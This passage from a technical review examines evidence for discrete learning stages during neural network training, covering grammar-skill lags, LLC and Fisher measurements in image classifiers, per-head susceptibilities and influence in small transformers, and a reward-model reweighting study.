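Route similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or higher in every area. Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints before accuracy began its sustained rise, so this result rests on fewer than ten checkpoints. A shared trend could also explain it, as in the compression test on Pythia. They found the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters, which they tested without any extra training. This removes the doubt about tuning for the small model, but not for OLMoE.

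### Five grammatical skills under one smooth curve

Muckatira and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment, but on much smaller models. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested them on sentence pairs from BLiMP, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. From each pair they took the short phrase that decides which sentence is grammatical, such as "this sketch" versus "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. The lag is the number of steps between a model reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed pairs.

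To check whether exposure mattered, the researchers randomly divided the same pairs into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. This shows how large a lag can arise by chance, a kind of comparison that the POLCA and OLMoE studies lack. For five of the six grammatical patterns suitable for the test, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two of the three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, each trained from a different seed.

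| Pattern | Example | Lag in steps, across runs | Unexposed pairs reach 80% (median step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb, changed verb | Paula references / reference | 300–500 | 600 |
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / sketches | 100–500 | 700 |
| Subject and verb, changed noun | the students / student perform | 300–900 | 800 |
| Irregular participles | the mushroom went / gone bad | 500–600 | 1,000 |
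| Sentences with "there" | there is soon / willing to be | 400–500 | 1,100 |

The training loss fell smoothly from 7.59 nats at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, and the curve did not show when the model learned any of the five skills. This directly supports the idea that separate skills can develop at different times while the loss falls smoothly.

The evidence for sharp breakthroughs is weaker. For determiners and nouns, accuracy rose from 28% at step 300 to 70% at step 500, which looks abrupt. The underlying preference for the correct sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability, climbed more evenly, from −1.61 to −0.82 to +0.23. Much of the jump in accuracy came from this preference crossing zero in many sentence pairs at around the same time.

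It is debatable whether the lag amounts to grokking. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain more common words than phrases that don't, and Chang and Tu found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Randomly dividing the pairs doesn't control for this, so the unexposed pairs may lag simply because their words are rarer. Muckatira and colleagues also chose patterns whose transition would fit within the 2,000 steps. Of BLiMP's 67 patterns, they excluded 19 because the models learned them too early and 27 because accuracy never reached 80%, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such transitions are.

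The model also learned the five skills over overlapping periods. Their 80% points were 100 or 200 steps apart, while the lag between exposed and unexposed pairs was usually several hundred steps. At step 500, the model was partway through learning all five, with accuracy between 60% and 70% on each.

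## Image classifiers: few landscape measurements and several meanings of "phase"

Image classifiers assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The labels let researchers check which categories a network can already tell apart, so these networks are a natural place to look for the kind of overlap that Muckatira and colleagues found between grammatical skills. But researchers have made few landscape measurements of them during training, and much of the work on their "phases" is about something other than stages in time.

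### The LLC of a ResNet trained on small photographs

Lau and colleagues tracked the LLC of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of a picture. The researchers wanted to know whether training settings that improve accuracy on new pictures also produce simpler networks, so they varied one setting at a time and estimated the LLC at evenly spaced checkpoints.

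| Setting | Range | LLC estimates per run | Lower LLC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (step size in training) | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30 | Higher values |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 40 | Lower values |
| Momentum (how far earlier steps carry over) | 0 to 0.9 | 20 | Higher values |
| Penalty on large weights | 0 to 0.1 | 30 or 50 | Higher values |

The settings that lowered the LLC also tended to raise test accuracy. In most runs the training loss fell to nearly zero, so the networks differed in LLC but hardly at all in loss. This is good evidence that the LLC measures something the loss doesn't. The LLC might also produce false alarms, because developers usually change the learning rate during a run and that alone might change the LLC. However, Lau and colleagues only compared runs with fixed learning rates.

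They report no stage boundaries and leave detecting transitions to future work. Their curves would be poorly suited to it anyway. The estimates are 1,000 steps apart, or about ten passes through the training set with batches of 512 pictures, so the curves show no detail in the first ten passes, when accuracy usually rises fastest. Each curve also averages five runs from different seeds. If each run jumped sharply but at a different step, the average would show a gentle slope.

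Lau and colleagues studied a second image classifier, a network of 1.9 million parameters that recognises handwritten digits, but estimated its LLC only after training. The LLC was about 1,000 and varied little across 80 training runs. These estimates don't show how the network developed during training.

### A map of ImageNet at five points in training

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used the same noisy sampling to produce a map instead of a single number. They studied Inception-v1, a convolutional network from 2014, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. During the random walk around a checkpoint, they recorded the loss on each of 10,000 pictures. Two pictures count as similar if their losses rise and fall together, which suggests that the network relies on the same parameters for both. The map places similar pictures close together.

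They drew this map at five points in training. At the start it had no structure apart from a few outliers. By step 710, animals had begun to separate from objects, and by step 1,388 dogs formed their own cluster. Many other groups had separated by step 3,290, and at step 5,298 the map largely matched the category tree from which ImageNet takes its labels.

A progression from broad categories to narrow ones is plausible, but Adam and colleagues judged it by eye, and five maps can't show whether dogs separated suddenly or over hundreds of steps. For the trained network, they also calculate how much more often than chance a picture's 30 nearest neighbours belong to the same branch of the category tree. Calculating this score at many checkpoints, separately for each level of the tree, would give curves in which one could look for jumps. They describe applying their method across training checkpoints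 as a key direction for future work.

The maps also depend on the sampler. A weak pull back to the checkpoint grouped pictures by similar colour, while a strong pull grouped them by category. Even in an untrained network, ten sampling steps were enough to recover every picture's label, because noise in the last layer's weights raises or lowers the loss of all pictures with the same label together, whether or not the network has learned anything about them. Adam and colleagues therefore did not count pictures with the same label as neighbours in their maps. Researchers who track a landscape measure through training would benefit from running it on an untrained network first.

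### Critical learning periods

Research on Fisher information in image classifiers predates all of this work. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, started from the biological finding that some animals never develop normal vision if they lack normal visual input early in life. They blurred a network's training images for part of its training and then restored the sharp ones. Blurring the images early in training did lasting damage to accuracy, while the same blur later did much less.

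Lost training time can't explain the damage from blurred pictures, because replacing the pictures with random noise, which contains no information about them, did less damage. The researchers' explanation is that a network trained on noise learns nothing about natural pictures, whereas one trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail.

Achille and colleagues also measured the Fisher information of the weights, the total curvature that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B. In Achille's network, the Fisher information rose early in training and then fell. To find when the network was most vulnerable, they blurred the images for 40 or 60 passes, starting at different points in training, and recorded the damage each time. The damage correlated strongly with the Fisher information.

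The blur experiments are interventions, so they are better evidence that a particular period matters than most of the correlations in this field. Similarly, BERT did worst when Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty in the middle of the early loss drop. The link to Fisher information is less secure. Both curves are smooth, and the researchers fitted one to the other with an exponential function, so a shared trend could explain much of the match. The rise and fall also doesn't seem to be general. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace fell early and rose late, and its shape depended on the units.

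Increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the critical periods longer and their edges less sharp. The Fisher curve has one broad rise and fall, which might mark a single sensitive period but does not show a sequence of stages.

Networks damaged by early blur ended up with more Fisher information than normal ones. Achille and colleagues think the damaged networks had to memorise labels case by case. Adam and colleagues later found a result that fits this idea. When they deliberately mislabelled 1,000 training pictures, the loss on those pictures varied about twice as much during the random walk as the loss on the others. Memorised examples therefore seem to depend on more precise parameter values.

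*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the blur experiment to networks with two input pathways. Each pathway received one half of a CIFAR image. To imitate a cataract, the researchers shrank the image for one pathway to 8 by 8 pixels and then enlarged it.

### Counting transitions in three ResNets

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) makes the most direct claim about transitions in image classifiers. It counts transitions in 75 training runs and finds that networks with fewer of them tend to be more accurate. The count comes from the outputs of the network's layers, so it is not a landscape measure.

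The runs used ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. All had already learned ImageNet, and Jithendrakumar trained them further on a new dataset for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Every five epochs, a program took 1,000 training pictures and computed the class separability of the outputs at four places in the network:

separability = B / (W + B)

B measures how far each category's average output is from the overall average, and W measures how far the outputs for individual pictures are from their category's average. Separability is 0 if all categories have the same average and 1 if all pictures in a category produce identical outputs. The program counted a transition whenever separability at any of the four places had risen or fallen by more than 5% of its starting value since the last reading.

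The table gives the average number of transitions per run and, in brackets, the test accuracy. The last two columns give the correlation between transitions and accuracy, first for all runs on a dataset and then after removing differences between the three architectures.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | All runs | Architecture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 (85.5%) | 7.7 (79.6%) | 8.7 (74.0%) | −0.84 | +0.04 |
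| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 (56.6%) | 7.8 (49.1%) | 7.8 (46.2%) | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 6.6 (47.3%) | 8.2 (47.3%) | 8.6 (43.9%) | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 (64.9%) | 7.2 (65.7%) | 8.0 (63.1%) | −0.19 | −0.24 |

(CIFAR-10-C tests networks on pictures damaged by noise, blur or frost. These networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, so their counts are really a second sample of the first row.)

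The correlations of −0.84 and −0.87 come mostly from differences between architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 had few transitions and high accuracy, while the two deeper networks had many transitions and lower accuracy. Once these differences are removed, no correlation is statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, the number of layers alone predicted accuracy better than the number of transitions did, with a correlation of −0.93.

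Jithendrakumar puts more weight on another calculation, which removes only the linear trend with the number of layers and leaves a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. But the counts there jump from 0.8 to 7.8 between the two smaller networks and then stay level, so a linear adjustment doesn't remove all of the difference between architectures. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that, with only 15 runs, the stricter comparison doesn't establish the result.

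### What a threshold can and cannot show

The counts also give little reason to think that the transitions are separate events. Taking a reading every five epochs over fifty epochs allows only nine or ten comparisons. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 transitions over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.48, so seven runs must have had nine transitions and three must have had eight. The rule therefore flagged nearly every comparison as a transition, leaving hardly any intervals that could be stages between transitions.

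A smooth curve can produce the same counts. If separability rises in nine equal steps by a total of 40% of its starting value, each step is 4.4% and the program counts no transitions. If the total rise is 50%, each step is 5.6% and the program counts nine. A small difference in the speed of gradual change could explain a gap as large as the one between ResNet-18 and the deeper networks. But a network whose separability doubled in a single jump and otherwise stayed flat would have a count of one.

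The count may therefore mostly measure how much separability changed over the run. This would fit one of Jithendrakumar's suggestions, that networks with few transitions stay closer to their ImageNet starting point and keep more of what they learned there. Sampling noise could also push some changes over the threshold for a transition if the program drew new pictures for every reading, because 1,000 pictures contain only about five from each of TinyImageNet's 200 categories.

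Trying other thresholds would help, but the separability curves were not saved. As a partial check, Jithendrakumar notes that rank correlations, which ignore the size of the counts, show a similar pattern. That check only helps if a different threshold would leave the runs in the same order. In the smooth example above, the two networks would tie at other thresholds, with nine transitions each at 4% and none at 6%.

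A better test would take readings many times per epoch and look at the distribution of changes between consecutive readings. If the transitions are discrete, most changes should be close to zero and a few should be much larger, with a clear gap between the two groups. The large changes should also stay large when the readings are closer together, whereas the steps of a smooth curve shrink in proportion to the interval.

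### Three meanings of "phase"

In Jithendrakumar's study, as in the work on the small transformer, a phase is a period in the training of one network. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, use the word for a region of training settings. They trained about 2,500 networks, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. They varied the temperature (how noisy training is) and the load (the amount of data relative to the size of the network), two concepts borrowed from statistical physics.

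Following a scheme that Yang and colleagues published in 2021, they divide the trained networks into five phases:

| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Path between two trained copies | Similarity of the copies' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitted and undersized | High | High | Loss rises along the way | Not used |
| Underfitted | High | High | Loss falls along the way | Not used |
| Undersized | Low | Low | Loss rises along the way | Not used |
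| Generalising | Low | Low | No barrier | High |
| Overfitted | Low | Low | No barrier | Low |

Three of these four measurements describe the loss or its landscape, so the zoo is a large collection of landscape measurements on image classifiers. But a boundary between two of these phases separates networks trained with different settings, so it doesn't imply that any one network changes suddenly during training. The boundaries are closer to the transitions in the Bayesian theory, which also depend on the amount of data. The whole scheme could not serve as an alarm during a single run, because the last two columns require a second copy of the network trained from another seed.

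The zoo could still help researchers study stages in time. It contains about 55,000 checkpoints from 1,800 vision models, or roughly 30 per model, so they could check whether a candidate transition appears across many sizes, datasets and settings.

"Phase" has another meaning in the debate over the information bottleneck, a theory about how much a layer's output reveals about the network's input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that networks go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, in which their layers discard information about the input. Saxe and colleagues objected that the result doesn't hold for common kinds of units. The dispute is difficult partly because this information is hard to estimate.

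Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, avoided the estimate by training a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input image from a layer's output. They did this for a ten-layer ResNet, another convolutional network (VGG-11) and a one-layer classifier, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The reconstruction error stayed almost constant at first, then fell, and finally rose while accuracy was still improving.

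They prove that the fall and the later rise occur in a one-layer network with simplified data, in which each category has some clear examples and some faint ones. The network first becomes confident about the clear examples, so its outputs reveal which features are strongly present. As it becomes confident about the faint examples too, its outputs for both kinds become nearly the same, and the decoder can no longer tell them apart.

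These periods follow one another in a single training run, but their boundaries are turning points in a smooth curve. The pattern was clear only near the network's output and disappeared in layers close to the input. The pattern also describes how much of the picture remains in a layer, so it doesn't show when the network acquires a particular skill.

### How the vision studies do on the four tests

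Of the studies that follow networks through training, only Jithendrakumar's places boundaries by a fixed rule that doesn't look for a known change, and that rule flags almost every reading in the deeper networks. Jithendrakumar reports that transition times agreed to within one epoch across seeds, but this was almost guaranteed because readings were five epochs apart and nearly all of them were flagged. Schneider and Prabhushankar have better evidence of recurrence, since they trained each network five times and saw the same broad pattern across networks and datasets, but they were looking for that pattern.

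Achille and colleagues measured vulnerability to blur without using Fisher information, so it comes closest to a change established by other means. But they matched it to a smooth curve, not to a boundary.

Detecting a boundary during training would take a lot of compute with the LLC settings Lau and colleagues used. In the learning-rate experiments, each estimate took 3,000 steps with 2,048 pictures per step, or about 6.1 million pictures. A whole training run used 15.4 million, so the 30 estimates for one run processed about 12 times as many pictures as the training itself. The ImageNet map took three hours on four data-center GPUs for a single checkpoint. Measuring class separability takes far less compute because it uses 1,000 pictures every five epochs, and a developer could easily plot the whole curve during training instead of reducing it to a count.

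## Measuring many parts of a model instead of the whole

Researchers studying language models have recorded the loss on each token during the random walk, as Adam and colleagues did for each picture, and have also run the walk on one attention head at a time. They hope separate measurements will reveal transitions that a single LLC does not distinguish. POLCA splits the loss for a similar reason. Researchers have now applied these methods to a model with 9 billion parameters, but only after its training had ended. The largest model followed through training in the studies below had 14 million parameters.

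### Refined LLCs of sixteen attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, returned to the 3-million-parameter transformer with the five known stages. They refined the LLC in two ways, which can be combined:

- By component: the sampler changes the parameters of a single attention head and keeps all the others at their checkpoint values.
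- By data: the sampler computes the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the usual training text.

The rest of the calculation stays the same. A head's refined LLC on code is roughly how much information its parameters hold about patterns in code.

The LLC curves of the model's sixteen heads started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their roles. Wang and colleagues had established those roles separately, from attention patterns and ablations. Besides the two previous-token heads and two induction heads already known, the model has one head that attends to the current token and eleven multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had low LLCs, and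 heads that had memorised many sequences had high ones.

Induction is especially useful in code because variable names and syntax repeat often, and the induction heads had higher LLCs on code than the second layer's multigram heads. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Ablating that head mostly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with it specialising in code. The LLC curves on code therefore distinguished the heads that form in the induction stages, but the stage boundaries still came from the whole-model LLC.

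The refined LLCs also revealed a change that nobody had described. Wang and colleagues generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams, and measured the heads' LLCs on that text. Around stage LM3, these LLCs began to fall below those on ordinary text, even in first-layer heads that seemed only to predict multigrams. The researchers guessed that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to supporting heads in the second layer. Further experiments supported this guess. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped predict one set of multigrams, but by step 50,000 it mainly helped close brackets. This reorganisation happened during LM4 and LM5, so it may account for some of the learning in the long last stage, where Hoogland and colleagues had identified nothing.

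That is better evidence of discovery than most landscape measurements offer. But Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed over training, and a developer in the middle of a run would have only the first part of each curve.

### What a susceptibility measures

Estimating a refined LLC requires new walks for every dataset. Susceptibilities avoid this by estimating how a head's measure would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given kind of text. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked susceptibilities through the training of the same small transformer.

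To define a susceptibility, replace a small share h of the original data q with data of another kind, q′:

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

At each setting of the parameters that the walk visits, let φ be the rise in loss on the original data since the checkpoint, and let ΔL be the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the walk and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The second equality makes the method practical. Nobody needs to change the data and sample again, because a walk on the original data gives the covariance with the loss on any other dataset, or even on a single token.

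Suppose q′ is code, and the sampler visits four settings of an induction head and four of a multigram head. The numbers here are invented, and a real walk would visit many more settings. For simplicity, the loss on ordinary text rises by the same amounts for both heads. The last two columns show how much more the loss rose on code than on ordinary text.

| Setting | Rise on ordinary text (nats) | Extra rise on code, induction head | Extra rise on code, multigram head |
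|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

The covariance is 0.0005 for the induction head and −0.00025 for the multigram head, so their susceptibilities to code are −0.0005 and +0.00025. With nβ set to 30, as in Wang and colleagues' work, switching 1% of the data to code would lower the induction head's average rise from 0.05 to 0.04985 nats and increase the multigram head's to 0.050075. The averages change because more code makes weight settings that do badly on code less probable. For the induction head, these settings are also the worst on ordinary text, so its average falls.

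Wang and colleagues read a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps predict that kind of text, and a positive one as a sign that it hinders prediction. The second reading is doubtful because, in the example, damaging the multigram head makes predictions worse on code too. The susceptibility is positive simply because predictions worsen less on code than on ordinary text.

They also describe a susceptibility as approximately the rate at which a head's refined LLC changes with the data. But the two can have opposite signs, because φ always uses the loss on the original data. In the example, the induction head's susceptibility is negative, but its LLC would rise from 1.5 to about 1.5075 if recomputed on the new mixture.

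### Susceptibilities through the training of a small model

Wang and colleagues computed sixteen susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 260,000 tokens in context. They then mapped the tokens with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping neighbours close. Two tokens lie near each other on the map if the heads respond to them similarly.

The researchers drew the map at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They chose these checkpoints for being at or near the ends of known stages, so the maps can't independently test where the boundaries are. They also sorted tokens into eight kinds, such as numbers or the ends of words, and plotted each head's average susceptibility to each kind through training.

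The susceptibilities to induction tokens stayed small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they began to rise rapidly. On the map, induction tokens separated from the others between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Both results fit what was already known about LM4.

The susceptibilities of spaces, tabs and line breaks began to change around step 1,000. By step 9,000, a group of these tokens that came after a series of other spaces had split off from the main body of the map. By the end of training, the group was ordered roughly by the number of spaces before each token, so the model seems to have learned to count spaces. Nobody had been looking for this, so it is a good example of a landscape measure revealing an unknown structure. Wang and colleagues can't yet explain how the model counts them. All four training runs ended with such a structure, but the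 group split off from the main body in only two. The model's small vocabulary may also have made the structure more prominent by turning many spaces into separate tokens.

A single pattern, in which all sixteen heads responded in the same direction, accounted for 98.8% of the variance in susceptibilities at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. This resembles the trend shared by the components of Pythia-1B. Induction tokens separated mostly along a second pattern, which accounted for only 2.6% of the variance at the end. An alarm that summed the heads' susceptibilities would have been dominated by the shared pattern and could easily have missed the separation.

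### Influence between tokens in a 14-million-parameter model

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* followed Pythia-14M using a related quantity, the influence of one example on another. This is minus the covariance between their losses during the walk, and it estimates how the loss on the second example would change if the first were given more weight in training.

In theory, influence should change sharply at a transition. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability p to one solution and 1 − p to another, and that the average losses under the two solutions differ by a on the first example and by b on the second. Uncertainty about the solution then adds

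p(1 − p) · ab

to the covariance. This is 0.25ab when the solutions are equally probable, 0.09ab when one has a probability of 90%, and zero when one has all of it. The peak should be highest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most, so it would reveal both when a transition happens and which data it concerns. However, a walk tied to a single checkpoint may never reach the second solution, so the peak need not appear in practice.

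The researchers first tested the idea on a small linear network that learned facts about eight animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same extra weight hindered its learning about the sparrow. Retraining the network without the dog gave similar curves.

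The researchers measured influence between six classes of tokens at several public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. Influence between induction tokens began to strengthen around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then weakened. The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the researchers trained their own model of the same design and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps.

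The researchers tested this model on random token sequences, each repeated twice in a row. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences changed suddenly as the induction heads formed, while the influence between non-repeated tokens did not. This shows that a landscape measure can follow a sharp transition in a 14-million-parameter model. It would not have detected the transition earlier than an ordinary test, because the heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did. The researchers also had to design the test sequences with induction in mind.

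Their last experiment shows why the timing of a transition might matter to a developer. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. In each run, they gave induction tokens four times the normal weight during a different 500-step window. When the window began at step 4,000 or 5,000, induction heads formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 normally. Most earlier windows delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly, though one starting at step 2,000 made little difference. In the normal run, the influence curve fell fastest during the period when extra weight helped.

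### Hundreds of clusters in finished Pythia models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for many more patterns, but only in trained models. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and linked each to its 45 nearest neighbours. A program then searched for clusters with few links to the outside and found 510.

The clusters reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those that mark italics. The words "will", "must" and "should" fall into the same cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. About half of the clusters, 259, had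 a matching feature. This is reasonable support for the clusters, although the features came from a different model.

Unlike the bracket measurements in Pythia-1B, this approach doesn't require anyone to choose a pattern in advance. In Gordon and colleagues' theory, a model's response to a pattern is close to zero before the model learns the pattern and grows as the model learns it. If so, new clusters should appear as the model acquires new skills, though *Towards Spectroscopy* doesn't test this.

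The method has trouble with larger models. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it found between 241 and 358 clusters, though one would expect a larger model to distinguish more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, or that responses to many more patterns blur the clusters. A change in the number of clusters may therefore reflect the sampling more than the model. Tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster were still more likely than randomly chosen tokens to be neighbours in the larger models, but this is a fairly weak test, since it could hold even if a cluster lost many of its members.

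### Retraining a 9-billion-parameter reward model

The largest application so far is *Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026. Its researchers worked with a 9-billion-parameter reward model that tended to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The training data consist of pairs of answers, one marked as better. The researchers estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on three parts of a benchmark:

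- Easy, where the correct answer is also the longer or more formatted one
- Normal, where both answers have the same style
- Hard, where the wrong answer is the longer or more formatted one

These estimates form a matrix χ with a row for each part of the benchmark and a column for each training pair. The researchers looked for the smallest changes v to the training pairs' weights that satisfy χv = dμ, where dμ lists the desired changes in loss. They aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, then retrained the model with the new weights. A second version set fifteen separate targets for subjects such as math and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

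| Benchmark | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| All three parts | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45.2 to 17.0 points. The model relied less on style, but its accuracy on answers of equal style did not improve. Both versions did somewhat worse on the separate benchmark. The weights worked on models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family without being recomputed, and partly on a model from another family.

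Retraining is a strong test, and it shows that susceptibilities can carry useful information at this scale. But the researchers measured only one checkpoint, after training had ended, and they measured how benchmark losses responded rather than how individual parts of the model did. The result is therefore not evidence that the reward model went through stages or that susceptibilities would have detected them.

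### The price of more signals

| Study | Parameters | Followed training? | Checkpoints | What it tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined LLCs, Wang and colleagues | 3 million | Yes | Curves over the whole run | 16 heads on each dataset |
| *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues | 3 million | Yes | Four maps, plus curves | 16 heads × 8 kinds of token |
| *Influence Dynamics* | 14 million | Yes | Several public ones; about 200 in a new run | Pairs of token classes |
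| Gordon and colleagues | 14 million to 1.4 billion | No | One per model | Up to 510 clusters |
| *Patterning in Practice* | 9 billion | No | One | 3 or 15 benchmark losses |

The amount of sampling varies widely. For Pythia-14M's public checkpoints, the influence measurements used four walks of 200 steps with 64 sequences per step. That is 51,200 sequences, half as many as the model trains on in 100 steps, so a developer could repeat this quite often. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Gordon and colleagues' settings give four walks of 16,000 steps with 16 sequences per step, or about a million sequences, as many as the model trains on in 1,000 steps. They also had to compute the loss on all 780,000 tokens at each of the 400 points where they recorded results.

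They ran this on 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours for a single checkpoint. Measuring the whole-model LLC of a Pythia model five times as large took about 3.5 GPU-hours. At 4,800 GPU-hours each, measuring all 154 public checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model would take about 740,000 GPU-hours.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide which changes matter. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads. Tracking each head on the ten broad kinds of token that Gordon and colleagues use would produce 1,280 curves, and using their 510 clusters instead would produce more than 65,000. Checking the 1,280 curves at every public checkpoint would take about 196,000 comparisons. If noise caused a false alarm in one of every thousand comparisons, there would be nearly 200 false alarms in one training run. Many would probably come in bursts, since heads tend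 to change together, and a burst could easily look like a real transition.

Gordon and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to label their clusters, then reviewed the labels by hand. Repeating this through training would also require matching clusters between checkpoints, because a cluster can split, merge or vanish. Automatic labels could make the volume of clusters manageable, but they describe only the text in a cluster. Researchers would still need experiments such as ablations to learn what the model does with that text. They have not yet worked out the mechanism of the space-counting structure, even though the model containing it has only sixteen heads.

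## Whether transitions stay separate as models and data grow

If the main transitions in a large model stayed far enough apart to show up separately in a single curve, researchers would not need to track thousands of curves. None of the studies so far tested this directly by training one kind of model at several sizes and measuring the spacing between its transitions.

The most clearly separated stages come from one of the narrowest tasks. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, an agent learned to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret (the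 gap between the reward it collected and the most it could have collected) sharply decreased. Its LLC, defined with regret in place of the loss, sharply increased.

The table lists this case with the others. "Blind" means a rule placed the boundaries without using any information about the change being looked for.

| Case and size | Measure | Checkpoints | Boundaries found blind? | Same across seeds? | Seen during training? |
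|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning*, gridworld agent | LLC and regret | Curve over the run | Steps also visible in regret | Main example is one agent | Afterwards |
| Hoogland and colleagues, transformer, 3 million | LLC | Curve over the run | Yes | First four of five stages | Afterwards |
| *Influence Dynamics*, Pythia-14M design | Influence between tokens | About 200 | No, looked for induction | One new run | Afterwards |
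| Kangaslahti and colleagues, 9 and 40 million | Loss split by direction | Every 20 or 200 steps | Yes, but the rule always finds one | Not tested | Afterwards |
| Muckatira and colleagues, 35 to 130 million | Grammar scores | 20 | No, chose the skills | Mostly, in three runs | Afterwards |
| Chen and colleagues, BERT, 110 million | Attention and grammar scores | Uneven, to step 300,000 | No, looked for grammar | Yes, in three runs | Afterwards |
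| Aoyama and colleagues, 50 million to 6.9 billion | Induction-head attention | 30 in each model they trained | No, looked for induction | Yes, three seeds in six set-ups | Afterwards |
| Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Fisher trace and others | 154 | None reported | One run | Afterwards |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion | LLC | Steps 2,000 to 90,000 | None reported | One run per size | Afterwards |
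| Li and colleagues, OLMoE, 7 billion | Loss and benchmark scores | 10 | No, grouped by time of change | One run | Afterwards |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | LLC | 20 to 50 | None reported | Averaged over five runs | Afterwards |
| Jithendrakumar, ResNets, 18 to 101 layers | Class separability | Every five epochs | Yes, by threshold | Yes, but it flagged nearly every reading | During |

No case isolates the effect of scale, because model size, breadth of task and checkpoint spacing all vary together. The small models appeared to change in steps and the large ones smoothly, but the small models also had narrower tasks or shorter training, and researchers measured them more often. The gridworld agent had one thing to learn. The 3-million-parameter transformer read about 5 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for each Pythia model, and OLMoE's ten checkpoints are about 120,000 steps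 apart.

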